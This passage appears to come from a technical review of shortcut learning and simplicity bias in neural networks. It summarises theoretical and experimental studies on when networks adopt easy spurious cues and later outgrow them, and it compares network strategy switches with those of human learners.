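Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, express availability as a speed of learning. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which records how much a gradient step on one example changes the network's output for another. In a very wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training, and mathematicians can split the network's outputs over the dataset into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue λᵢ. With a squared-error loss, the share of pattern i that the network has still to learn after time t is

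exp(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose two patterns have eigenvalues of 3 and 1. When ηt = 1, the network has learned 95% of one and 63% of the other. Unlike under the logistic loss, the faster pattern does not starve the slower one.

Lim and colleagues proved that, for linear networks and data that form clusters, patterns aligned with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. A shortcut creates large clusters. If 95% of the waterbirds in a dataset appear over water, those images form a large cluster, and training fits it first.

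Large clusters also keep more influence after training has finished. When the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to each other, all at a distance of 1 from zero, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

πₖ / (V + πₖ)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data and V is the average variance within clusters. For clusters with 90% and 10% of the data and a variance of 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If the variance is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91. Imbalance therefore matters much more when examples within a cluster differ widely. These are the weights of the best linear fit to the training data, so the preference here comes from the data and not from training stopping short of the best rule.

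Lim and colleagues proved a result that limits how much gradient starvation can explain. As the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the balance between cues in a linear network approaches the balance under squared error, which still favours the large clusters. In their experiments on Waterbirds and celebrity photographs, ResNet-18 adopted shortcuts whether it was trained with the usual loss, squared error or spectral decoupling.

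They also measured availability by calculating how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel's top eigenfunctions. On both photograph datasets, shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones, though only by about 0.02 after 1,000 training steps. However, they defined the shortcut labels after looking at what the trained network predicted on test images. The measurement can only compare cues that somebody has already proposed.

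It can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later. Lim and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a network from random starting weights. The background was consistently less available than the true labels, yet the network's final predictions followed the background more closely than they followed the birds. The network had begun by calling every bird a land bird, which was right for 78% of the training images. The true labels were closer to this crude rule than the background labels were, so they scored higher. The network then moved on to the background, which had a predictivity of 0.95. A developer who trusted the early scores would have dismissed the background, even though it caused the later failures.

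### Easy for which network?

Whether a cue is easy depends on the network as well as the data. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats in photographs where most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. Starting from random weights, the network relied on colour. When it had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the features that distinguish the two species were easier for it to use than colour, and it relied mostly on those features.

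Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that simplicity bias comes largely from the ReLU function in the neurons and is not an inevitable result of gradient steps. They used a computer to design replacement functions by repeatedly training a network with a fixed function, then adjusting that function to improve the network's accuracy on separate images.

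They applied this to images that paired a digit with a photograph, similar to those of Shah and colleagues but with ten classes. A network with ReLU neurons used only the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Replacing ReLU with one function made the network rely more on the photograph, and replacing it with another made it rely more on the digit. However, networks still came to rely mainly on the digit if training continued long enough. The researchers also needed images in which only the preferred cue was informative, so they had to know which cue they wanted.

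For ordinary image classification, the best activation functions that the computer search found when starting from ReLU closely resembled those already in use and improved accuracy very little. Simplicity bias therefore seems well suited to standard image benchmarks, whose test images contain the same cues as their training images.

### A proof that the shortcut comes first

In the two-cue model, both cues are equally simple in form and neither ever fails in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a harder case, in which a simple cue that is sometimes wrong competes with a complex one. It gives the first proof that follows a two-layer ReLU network as it adopts a shortcut during ordinary training with minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

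Each input has d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. This is the core cue, and it is complex because neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number is the spurious cue. It equals the label in most examples (the majority group) and has the opposite sign in the rest (the minority group), which make up a fraction λ of the data. The other numbers are random.

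| First number | Second number | Label | Third number, majority | Third number, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training passes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** Every neuron has an incoming weight from the third number and an outgoing weight to the answer. In a very short opening phase, training brings the signs of these two weights into agreement.
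2. **Rapid growth.** The weights on the spurious cue then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR cue can also grow in proportion to their size, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer follows the third number on nearly every input.
3. **Suppression.** For most of the run, the network is confidently right about the majority and equally confidently wrong about the minority. The spurious weights grow more slowly as the majority's errors disappear. The growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially as the margin rises, which is gradient starvation again.

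LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, with high probability, accuracy ends close to 100% on the majority and close to 0% on the minority, and that both get closer to these limits as d increases. This happens even though the network has seen roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if the spurious cue were absent. With a minority of 1%, the network would still score about 99% on an ordinary test set.

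Early narrowing alone doesn't show that a network has adopted a shortcut, because the speed comes from the cue's simplicity. The network commits to the spurious cue after a number of steps proportional to ln(ln d), while learning XOR on its own takes a number proportional to ln d. A shortcut run would therefore narrow sooner than a sound run on XOR alone. But if the label stayed linked to the third number in later use and lost its link to the first two, the same early commitment would be correct.

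The theorem assumes an extreme correlation: λ must shrink faster than 1/ln d as d grows, so the minority's share of the data approaches zero. Only the suppression phase needs this assumption. With a fixed minority, the spurious weights would stop growing when the two groups push on them equally hard, which happens at a margin of

ln((1 − λ) / λ)

For a minority of 10%, this margin is 2.2. Each majority example then has an error signal of 0.1 and each minority example 0.9, so the total pushes, 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, cancel. For a minority of 1%, the pushes cancel at a margin of 4.6, where the total error signal is much smaller. The minority errors still push the network towards XOR, and in simulations with a large enough fixed minority, some neurons eventually learned it while others kept the spurious cue.

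## Can a network outgrow an early shortcut?

An early warning is useful only if a network that relies on an easy cue early in training still relies on it at the end. In the XOR simulations, some neurons eventually learned the core cue while others kept the spurious one. Results on other tasks are also mixed, but they help identify the conditions under which a network stops relying on the easy cue.

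### Learning the core cue late

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on parity rules, which extend XOR to more inputs. The label depends on whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is even or odd. In a typical run, the core cue was the parity of ten inputs, and the spurious cue, which is much easier to learn, was the parity of four others. The two cues agreed in a share p of the examples. The network received fresh examples throughout training, so it could not memorise them.

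With p = 0.9, the network followed the spurious cue before it had learned anything of the core cue, which it learned later. Even with p = 0.99, it eventually fitted the core rule perfectly. In these runs, an alarm based on early reliance would have correctly detected the shortcut but wrongly predicted that the network would fail to learn the core rule.

The delay can be long, however. As in the XOR model, a network that has learned only the spurious cue settles where the pushes from the two groups balance, with error signals of 1 − p for examples that fit the cue and p for exceptions. Both groups push the core weights in the right direction, with a total strength of p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p. Without a spurious cue, every example would start with an error signal of 0.5. The network therefore begins to learn the core cue at

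4p(1 − p)

times the normal speed. This is 0.64 for p = 0.8, 0.36 for p = 0.9 and 0.04 for p = 0.99. In the experiments, the time needed to learn the core cue hardly changed until p reached about 0.8 and then rose steeply. Simpler spurious cues caused longer delays because the slowdown began sooner, but even a spurious cue nearly as complex as the core one held the network back.

Outgrowing a shortcut also changes how concentrated the evidence is. Qiu and colleagues treat the network's output as the sum of a core part and a spurious part. For p = 0.9, minimising their loss formula gives the best spurious margin at each stage of core learning:

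| Core margin | Best spurious margin | Spurious share of the total | Effective number of cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 22% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10% | 1.4 |

In this idealised calculation, the network narrows onto the spurious cue, widens as it learns the core cue, and then narrows again onto the core cue. A single measurement of 1.4 effective cues could therefore come from either narrowing. The spurious margin levels off instead of disappearing. This matches the experiments at high p, where the spurious cue stayed in the network long after the network had learned the core cue. At p = 0.6, the spurious cue gradually faded.

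### When a complex rule pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the move to a complex cue by treating learning as compression. Suppose someone has a set of training images without labels, and you want to send them the labels in as few bits as possible. You could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. A simple rule is cheap to send but needs more corrections. The total cost is

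L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. The theory says that a trained network behaves like the rule with the lowest total. Because the cost of corrections grows with N and the cost of the rule does not, a complex rule overtakes a simple one when

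N > (L(complex) − L(simple)) / (D(simple) − D(complex))

For example, suppose colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and takes 50 bits to describe, while shape is right 95% of the time and takes 1,000 bits. A third rule uses marks specific to the places where the images were made. It is always right in the training data but takes 10,000 bits. D is 0.72 for colour, 0.29 for shape and 0 for the third rule.

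| Training examples | Colour rule | Shape rule | Marks rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 772 bits | 1,286 bits | 10,000 bits | Colour |
| 10,000 | 7,269 bits | 3,864 bits | 10,000 bits | Shape |
| 100,000 | 72,243 bits | 29,640 bits | 10,000 bits | Marks |

Shape is the favoured cue between about 2,200 and 31,400 training examples. If colour were right 94% of the time, the lower limit would rise to about 23,000. More data can therefore move a network away from a simple shortcut, and even more data can lead it to a complicated one if the complicated cue predicts the training labels better than the core cue does. In that case, limiting the data keeps the network from adopting the complicated shortcut.

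Marty and colleagues tested both limits by training a small network to sort handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest. To test the lower limit, they made shape predict the label perfectly and colour predict it 75% of the time. To test the upper limit, they flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape was right only 85% of the time. They also made colour useless on its own by pairing red with the high label in half the images and with the low label in the other half. But a pattern along the edge of each image showed which half it belonged to, so a network that memorised all 100 patterns could use colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

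The networks switched cues at roughly the dataset sizes the theory predicted. Across many versions of the task, the correlation between predicted and observed sizes was 0.976. The theory, which considers only rules based on separate cues, predicts abrupt switches, but the networks switched gradually.

The researchers estimated L from how many examples a network needed to learn each cue with the other cues scrambled, so a "simple" rule is one that this kind of network learns quickly. The theory can predict when a network will stop preferring colour, but it does not explain why colour was easier to learn. The theory also suggests that earlier training on other data helps because a rule about shape takes fewer new bits to describe when the network already has useful shape features.

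The main limitation for an early alarm is that Marty and colleagues trained a new network to convergence for each dataset size, so they compared finished networks and did not track how one network's reliance on colour changed during training. The theory gives no reason to expect that a network with only 1,000 images will stop relying on colour if it is trained for longer.

### A contest between training examples

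Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) followed a network's shift from colour to shape within a single training run in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. In their version of the digit task, colour matched the label in 90% of the training images. The network learned colour rapidly at the start, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Colour had an early advantage partly because it explained 25% of the variation between images, compared with 17% for the digit class.

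Their model borrows from evolutionary game theory, which biologists use to study how behaviours spread through a population. Each training example is a player with two strategies. Its gradient can mainly strengthen either the part of the network that detects the core cue or the part that detects the shortcut. The payoff is how much the example's own loss falls after the update, and strategies with higher payoffs spread.

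The shortcut can win this contest even if every example would do better if all of them used the core cue. Suppose a core example gains 4 when the update favours the core part and 0 when it favours the shortcut part, while a shortcut example gains 3 in the first case and 2 in the second. Each example then gains 4 if all use the core cue and 2 if all use the shortcut. But in an even mixture, core examples average 2 and shortcut examples average 2.5, so the shortcut spreads. The core cue spreads here only when more than two-thirds of the examples already use it.

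When a network trains on the whole dataset at each step, the model compares every example with the population average, and the shortcut takes over. Small random batches change this because some will by chance contain mostly core examples, which then receive high payoffs. Li and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the core strategy wins in the long run with small batches. In experiments, smaller batches also reduced shortcut bias. The examples' gradients separated mainly by digit after training with batches of 128, but mainly by colour after full-batch training.

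Random noise in the images, by contrast, strengthened the shortcut. In the model, memorising noise uses up the training signal that the network needs to learn the core cue, so the core cue has only a limited time to catch up. In one simulation, the core part started far behind and overtook the shortcut part when the signal faded slowly, but not when it faded quickly. Li and colleagues therefore warn that heavy early learning of a shortcut may be hard to reverse.

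The proofs drastically simplify a real network by assuming that separate core and shortcut parts already exist and that each example uses one or the other. In the comparison of batch sizes, accuracy was 98.1% with small batches and 97.1% with full batches, but both figures come from images with the usual link between colour and label. They do not show how accurate either network would be if that link changed.

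### Does weight decay set the delay?

According to Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, weight decay determines how long a network keeps a shortcut. If the shortcut solution needs larger weights than the core solution, the steady shrinking of the weights should eventually move the network from one to the other. The predicted delay is proportional to

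(1 / γ) × ln(V(shortcut) / V(core))

where V is the sum of the squared weights in each solution and γ is the rate of shrinkage, which is roughly the learning rate times the strength of the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, γ is 0.0001. If V must fall to a quarter of its value, the formula gives about 13,900 steps, or 28 epochs of 500 steps. Halving the decay doubles the wait. Very weak decay should leave the shortcut in place, and very strong decay should prevent the network from learning anything well.

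Truong and Truong tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders, which matched the class 95% of the time in the main sweep. Networks with the weakest decay did best there, although they were expected to keep the shortcut. They reached 58–69% accuracy on photographs without borders, compared with 55–58% at intermediate strengths and 26–44% at high strengths. The delay also did not follow the predicted formula. A larger network, ResNet-18, did perform best at an intermediate strength, but on Waterbirds no strength helped, and accuracy on the worst group of images stayed between 7% and 9%.

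The theory's central assumption, that shortcuts need larger weights, is also doubtful. Truong and Truong argue for it on the grounds that shortcuts concentrate the evidence in a few directions, but elsewhere they explain early shortcut learning by saying that shortcuts need smaller weights. In the two-cue model from the previous section, the easier cue reached a given margin with smaller weights, so weight decay would have favoured it.

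Their results are more informative about how reliable the shortcut has to be. With the decay strength fixed at 0.1, they varied how often the border matched the class:

| Border matches the class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

With ten classes, 10% is no better than guessing. The network learned a good deal about the objects when there were a modest number of exceptions, but without them it learned nothing it could use once the border was gone.

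### When the delay becomes permanent

Qiu and colleagues trained their networks on an unlimited supply of new examples. When they instead reused a fixed set of 20,000, many runs never learned the core parity rule well, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. A likely reason is that a network can memorise a limited number of exceptions to the shortcut, which leaves no errors to drive learning of the core cue.

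Networks also do not always learn the spurious cue before the core one. In a second type of task, the rules had a staircase structure, in which learning one part makes the next easier, and networks learned both cues at the same time. Several methods for removing shortcuts assume that the spurious cue comes first. They train a network briefly, treat the examples it gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut, and give those examples more weight in a second round. This identified the exceptions well when the shortcut was much easier than the core cue. It worked poorly on a hard staircase task and on images that paired a cat or dog with a car or truck. Even with the best stopping time, accuracy on the worst group after the second round was only 42% on the staircase task and 53% on the images. Early behaviour is least informative when the spurious cue is about as hard as the core one.

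Longer training can even strengthen a network's simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) analyses two-layer networks that start with very small weights. Early in training, the fastest-growing neurons line up along a few directions determined by the data, however many neurons the network has. For data with an XOR-like pattern, the paper shows that these directions dominate completely if training continues indefinitely, assuming that a simplified four-neuron network behaves as it did in simulations.

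They looked for the same effect in ResNet-18, using a ten-class version of Shah and colleagues' digit-and-photograph pairs. At intervals during training, they took the features from the network's last hidden layer and trained a simple classifier on them to recognise the photographs in new images, where each photograph was paired with a random digit. The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256, so features from the middle of training were more useful for the new task than features from the end.

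Two further results limit this finding. First, the drop occurred only when the classifier had a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the classifier kept its accuracy, but its weights were about 50 times larger. The network still held the information about the photographs, but the digit features had grown so much that the other features were small by comparison. Second, the late drop disappeared when 5% of the training images paired a digit with the wrong class of photograph. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping training early when a simple rule can classify all the training data, though they note that this may reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

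### Retraining only the last layer

A network can encode a cue without relying on it, because a feature with a small weight in the last layer hardly affects the answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this to repair networks that had adopted shortcuts. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way on the biased data.
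2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which the spurious cue no longer predicts the label.

This was enough to match the best existing methods on many benchmarks. So the lower layers must have encoded the core cue well, even in networks whose answers followed the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues examined why the method works and found that mostly separate groups of neurons handled the core and spurious cues. The new last layer almost disconnected the spurious group. In the parity task, the average last-layer weight on core neurons was 1.6 times the weight on spurious neurons before retraining and 57 times afterwards. Even retraining on the original biased data, with a strong penalty on large weights, raised the ratio to 3.6. The method helped most early in training, when the network had begun to encode the core cue but still gave it little influence.

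Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data, retraining the last layer could raise accuracy for the worst-affected group but left networks susceptible to spurious correlations. This method also cannot recover a cue that the lower layers never learned. Qiu and colleagues note that networks trained on Waterbirds from random starting weights fail to learn the birds at all, whereas networks pretrained on ImageNet already encode them. Someone must also know what the spurious cue is to build the balanced dataset.

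Checking an early alarm therefore requires separate measurements of what the final network relies on and what it has learned. Attribution on the network's output could correctly show heavy reliance on a shortcut both in a network that a simple repair would fix and in one that has learned only the shortcut.

### When is early narrowing temporary?

The most important condition for outgrowing a shortcut is that the training data contain exceptions to it. The number of exceptions matters as well as their share of the data. If a cue is right 99% of the time, a dataset of 1,000 examples contains about 10 exceptions, which a network can easily memorise, while a dataset of 100,000 contains about 1,000. This helps explain how a network with unlimited fresh data could outgrow such a cue, while networks with fixed datasets kept relying on their shortcuts.

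Longer training helps only while those exceptions still produce errors. If the network has memorised them, or if there were none, more epochs mostly strengthen its reliance on the cue it already uses. Regularisation is less dependable. Small batches helped in the coloured-digit experiments, but the evidence that weight decay makes networks abandon shortcuts is weak and partly contradictory.

Early narrowing onto an easy cue is therefore most likely to be temporary when the data are plentiful, the cue fails fairly often, and the network can learn the core cue. A developer can check the size of the dataset at any time, but can count the cue's failures only after identifying which cue the network has narrowed onto.

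## Do people and networks narrow in the same way?

The studies described so far gave people and networks different tasks, so their narrowing is hard to compare. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave 99 people and 99 small networks the same task. Partway through, an easier cue began to predict the answer, and about half of each group suddenly started to use it. This match is weaker evidence that people and networks narrow in the same way because the researchers tuned the networks to resemble people. But the experiment shows how a learner can ignore a cue for a long time and then quickly switch to it.

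### The hidden colour rule

The participants watched clouds of 200 moving dots, either orange or purple, and pressed one of two keys. Some of the dots moved together along a diagonal while the others moved at random. Each key was correct for two opposite directions. Nobody told the participants which features mattered, so they had to learn from feedback after each response. The experiment had three phases:

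1. **Training.** For 200 trials the motion was fairly easy to see and the colour was random.
2. **Motion.** For another 200 trials, the share of dots moving together varied from 45% down to 5%. Colour was still random.
3. **Motion and colour.** Without any announcement, colour began to match the correct key on every trial. After 400 such trials, the participants answered a questionnaire, and the researchers then told them about the colour rule.

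Accuracy on the hardest trials shows who used colour. In the motion phase, people got 60% and 63% right at the two hardest levels and did not improve with practice, so any later jump in accuracy had to come from colour. Just before the researchers explained the rule, the 57 people who said in the questionnaire that they had used colour were right on 91.4% of the hardest trials, compared with 68.7% for the other 42.

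Networks cannot fill in a questionnaire, so Löwe and colleagues also needed a test based on behaviour alone. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each learner's accuracy on the hardest trials and calculated its slope at the midpoint:

slope = m × (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy) / 4

Here m measures how sharply the curve bends. The researchers also ran a control group for whom colour never became useful, and counted a learner as a sudden switcher only if their slope, adjusted for how well the curve fitted, was steeper than every slope in the control group. By this test 49 of the 99 people switched, and 39 of those 49 had also reported using colour. Because the human control group had only 20 members, about five of the 99 people would have passed by chance even if colour had made no difference, far fewer than the 49 who did.

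| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the two hardest levels before colour was useful | 60% and 63% | 58% and 60% |
| Sudden switchers | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay before the switch | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Switchers' accuracy on the hardest trials, just before and just after | 62%, then 83% | 66%, then 86% |

The human figures describe a selected group. Another 96 people never reached the third phase because they scored below 85% on the easier trials.

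### What happens behind a closed gate

Each network had just two inputs, one for motion (xₘ) and one for colour (x_c). An input was positive if it pointed to one key and negative if it pointed to the other. The network multiplied each input by a weight w and a gate g, then added the results:

output = gₘwₘxₘ + g_c w_c x_c + noise

The sign of the output determined the key. After every trial, a gradient step changed the weights and gates to reduce

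½(output − y)² + λ(|gₘ| + |g_c|)

where y is the correct answer, +1 or −1. The second term is an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each gate. Its pull stays equally strong however small the gate becomes, so it can close a useless gate completely. An L2 penalty, which charges for the square, pulls less and less as the gate shrinks. The researchers also added random noise to every update.

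A switch to colour develops as follows:

1. While colour is random, its pushes on the colour gate cancel out over many trials, and the penalty keeps the gate closed.
2. The colour weight behind the gate receives almost no learning signal, because its slope is multiplied by the gate. But the penalty does not apply to weights, so the noise gradually moves the colour weight away from zero, further in some networks than in others. This does not affect the answers while the gate is closed.
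3. Once colour predicts the answer, its pushes on the gate all point the same way. Leaving noise aside, the gate opens if |w_c| × |x_c| × error is greater than λ, where the error is the gap between the output and the correct answer.
4. An open gate lets the weight learn, and a larger weight opens the gate further. Growth compounds, as in the earlier two-cue model, and accuracy jumps.

Only some networks switched because the push on the gate generally has to exceed the penalty, λ, which was 0.07. When colour became useful, the average colour weight was 1.2 in networks that later switched and 0.4 in those that did not. The colour input had a typical size of 0.22, so with an error of 0.5 the push is 1.2 × 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.13 in the networks that switched, which is above the penalty, and only 0.04 in the others. The threshold is not strict, because errors vary from trial to trial and noise can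 also open a gate.

Löwe and colleagues call these hidden weights "silent knowledge". The term overstates what the networks knew, because the weights had grown through noise before colour predicted anything, when there was no rule to know. The networks that eventually switched began learning about colour within about five trials of the change, when the push on their colour gates rose, but their answers changed much later. To test whether the hidden weights mattered, the researchers gave 99 new networks the weights typical of switchers, and the share that switched rose from 46% to 71%.

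The gates also give a rough guide to how the networks spread their evidence across cues. In networks that switched, the motion and colour gates averaged 0.5 and 0 when colour became useful, 0.5 and 0.2 around the switch, and 0.2 and 0.7 at the end. If gate sizes stand in for attribution shares, the effective number of cues rose from 1.0 to 1.8 and then fell slightly to 1.7. However, gates are not attributions, and the averages may hide networks that dropped motion altogether. Still, moving to a new cue widened the evidence at first, as it did in the parity networks that outgrew a shortcut. A monitor that detects only a falling effective number could therefore miss the moment when a learner adopts a shortcut.

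The similar counts, 49 people and 46 networks, are weak evidence that people and networks switch by the same mechanism. The number of networks that switched depended on settings the researchers chose. None switched without noise in the updates, all switched with enough noise, and a stronger penalty made switches rarer and later. Networks with an L2 penalty or no penalty lacked the human-like spread of delays, and they did better as a group because they began using colour sooner. When the researchers added a hidden layer of 48 neurons and kept an L1 penalty, 18 of 99 networks switched suddenly. The experiment still shows that abrupt switching needs no special mechanism for insight, since small gradient steps can produce it.

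### Insight or shortcut?

Psychologists call the switch to colour an insight, because the person has discovered a better way to do the task. A machine-learning researcher would call the same switch a shortcut if colour later stopped predicting the answer. The behaviour up to that point is the same either way, as it was with the students who skipped letters, and the names differ only in what they assume about later use. In this experiment colour remained reliable to the end, so nobody did worse by relying on it.

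Gaschler, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Incidental covariation learning leading to strategy change*, did break the link between colour and position in a similar task. They told 66 volunteers to respond to the position of a patch of coloured squares within a frame. After two blocks, the patch's main colour began to match its position, but the instructions did not mention this. On some trials the patch sat in the middle of the frame, so only colour could guide the response. In the last three of 24 blocks, colour and position pointed to different keys on one trial in eight.

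People's choices on these conflict trials still leaned towards colour, but less than on the trials where position was ambiguous. This suggests that at least some people who had adopted colour kept using position too. The group's gradual rise in colour use was again an average of people who never used colour and people who abruptly began to rely on it.

People who switched could usually describe the rule, but those who knew it did not always use it. *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Internally Driven Strategy Shifts* (Schuck, Gaschler and colleagues, 2015), an earlier brain-imaging study with the same kind of task, found that some participants could report the link between colour and position afterwards although they had not used it. It also found that brain signals could predict a switch. Visual areas carried information about both colour and position, while the medial prefrontal cortex,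 a region at the front of the brain, at first carried information only about position. In people who went on to use colour, information about colour appeared there shortly before their behaviour changed.

The gated network also began learning about colour before its answers changed. In both cases, researchers who could see inside the learner could tell that the switch was coming, though they already knew to look for colour.

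### Simple answers first

People and networks also both tend to begin with a simpler rule than the task requires. The simplest rule is to give the same answer whatever the input. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, examine the best such answer, which is the average of the training labels when the loss is the squared error. The network described earlier, which began by calling every bird a land bird, was following a rule of this kind.

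Rubruck and colleagues proved that, under certain symmetry conditions, deep linear networks with bias terms learn this constant answer first. In experiments, image networks did the same even without bias terms when the images of different classes had enough in common. The researchers also showed people drawings of eight planets and asked which three plants belonged to each. Some plants belonged to several planets. Early in training, people picked the most widely shared plants too often, even for planets those plants didn't belong to, and the networks made the same kind of error. The first group had only ten people, trained over three days, but the pattern appeared again in 46 people tested online. The researchers cannot tell from this experiment what causes the pattern in people, because in networks either the architecture or the similarity of the inputs can produce it alone.

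The constant phase makes early narrowing harder to measure. If the output hardly depends on the input, every attribution is close to zero, and dividing tiny scores by a tiny total can make noise look like meaningful shares. An effective number of cues calculated from the first few steps may therefore describe a network that is not yet using any cue.

The next stage is usually a simple rule that works for most examples. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort eight drawings of bugs into good and bad. Sorting by a single feature, such as wing shape, was right for six bugs and wrong for the other two. For each person, the researchers trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on that person's sequence of 240 trials.

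With the exceptions mixed in from the start, both groups tended to learn the single-feature rule first. People got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block, which is worse than guessing and is what an observer would expect if many were applying the simple rule to every bug. All 63 networks in this condition also fell below chance on the exceptions at some point in the first half of training. The order of the examples affected how many learners moved on:

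| Order of examples | People who learned the exceptions | Networks that learned them | People left with the simple rule | Networks left with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions mixed in throughout | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Exceptions introduced gradually | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
| Exceptions common at first, then phased out | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

As in the dot experiment, the researchers tuned the networks, choosing the learning rate, noise level and rate of random errors that best matched people's average accuracy. The benefit of introducing exceptions gradually did not depend on that choice, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings they tried. Gradual introduction also helped people with ordinary bugs, but it made the networks slightly worse on them. This decline disappeared when the researchers added a final block with the usual mixture, so it seems to reflect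 what the networks had seen most recently.

### Can earlier learning block a better solution?

The Einstellung effect in chess players, where a familiar solution hides a better one, has a possible counterpart in networks. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, proposed the Einstellung Rigidity Index to measure it. The index compares a network that has already learned one task with a new network, both trained on a second task that contains a suspected shortcut. It has three parts:

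- **Adaptation delay** is the number of epochs the experienced network needs to reach a set accuracy, minus the number the new one needs.
- **Performance deficit** is the new network's final accuracy minus the experienced network's.
- **Relative reliance** is the accuracy that the experienced network loses when the researchers cover the suspected cue, minus the accuracy that the new network loses.

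An experienced network shows the warning pattern if it learns faster, ends up at least as accurate and loses more accuracy when the cue is covered. Gu and Shi tested for this with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The first task had eight categories. The second had four new ones, and every image in two of those four had a small magenta square in the top left corner.

The warning pattern did not appear. The new network was right on 62.8% of images with the square and 60.8% with it covered, so it relied slightly on the square. A network that simply continued training from the first task was right on 60.0% with the square and 69.5% with it covered. Its performance deficit was 2.8 percentage points, and its relative reliance was −9.5 − 2.0 = −11.5 points. Three other methods of continued training gave similar results, and a fifth did much worse on the new task. Gu and Shi conclude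 that the square distracted the experienced networks instead of serving as a shortcut. The evidence is limited to four runs of each method, and parts of the paper's discussion contradict its table on the direction of the effects.

The design also differs from that of the chess experiments, where a player's old solution gets in the way because the player learned it earlier. Here the magenta square appeared only in the second task, so the first task could not have taught the networks to use it. The test measures whether experience makes a network quicker to adopt a new shortcut, which is a different kind of rigidity.

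The second experiment by Rubruck and colleagues is closer to human Einstellung. Before the bug task, 1,027 people practised on other bugs. Some learned a rule based on one feature, and others learned an XOR rule that required two. When the later task included exceptions from the start, 42% of the one-feature group and 51% of the XOR group had learned them by the final block. Introducing the exceptions gradually raised this to 79% of the one-feature group and 73% of the XOR group, so it helped more after the narrower practice.

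Networks trained in the same way showed a similar pattern. To look for the reason, the researchers calculated how many independent directions the hidden layer used to represent the eight bugs, a measure similar to the effective number of cues. The layer used 1.09 directions after one-feature practice and 2.93 after XOR practice. When they froze the hidden layer so that practice could not compress it, the type of practice no longer affected how much gradual introduction helped.

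The researchers had to infer narrowing in people from response times, because people respond more slowly when a feature they attend to has changed since the previous trial. Those who came to attend most selectively to the useful feature during one-feature practice later benefited more from the gradual order. Selective attention therefore helped to predict who would have trouble when the neglected features began to matter. But the one-feature rule was entirely correct during practice, so selective attention did not indicate that anyone had learned the first task badly.

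### What carries over from people to networks?

People and networks both have difficulty recovering a neglected cue, though for different reasons, and this is one of the stronger parallels. A person who stops looking at a cue gets no evidence that it has become useful. A network still receives the input on every trial, but a closed gate or a compressed hidden layer weakens the learning signal, with much the same result. Both can also have information without using it. Some people notice a rule but do not apply it, and a network can encode a core cue that has little influence on its answers.

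The reasons for narrowing are less alike. People save time and effort by ignoring information. In the dot experiment, switchers took an average of 972 milliseconds to answer hard trials just before the switch and 819 just after. The network performs the same two multiplications whether a gate is open or closed, so closing one saves no computation. Using a cue incurs an artificial L1 penalty, which Löwe and colleagues suggest may correspond to limits on how many factors people consider. A standard network has no such limit and usually no such penalty.

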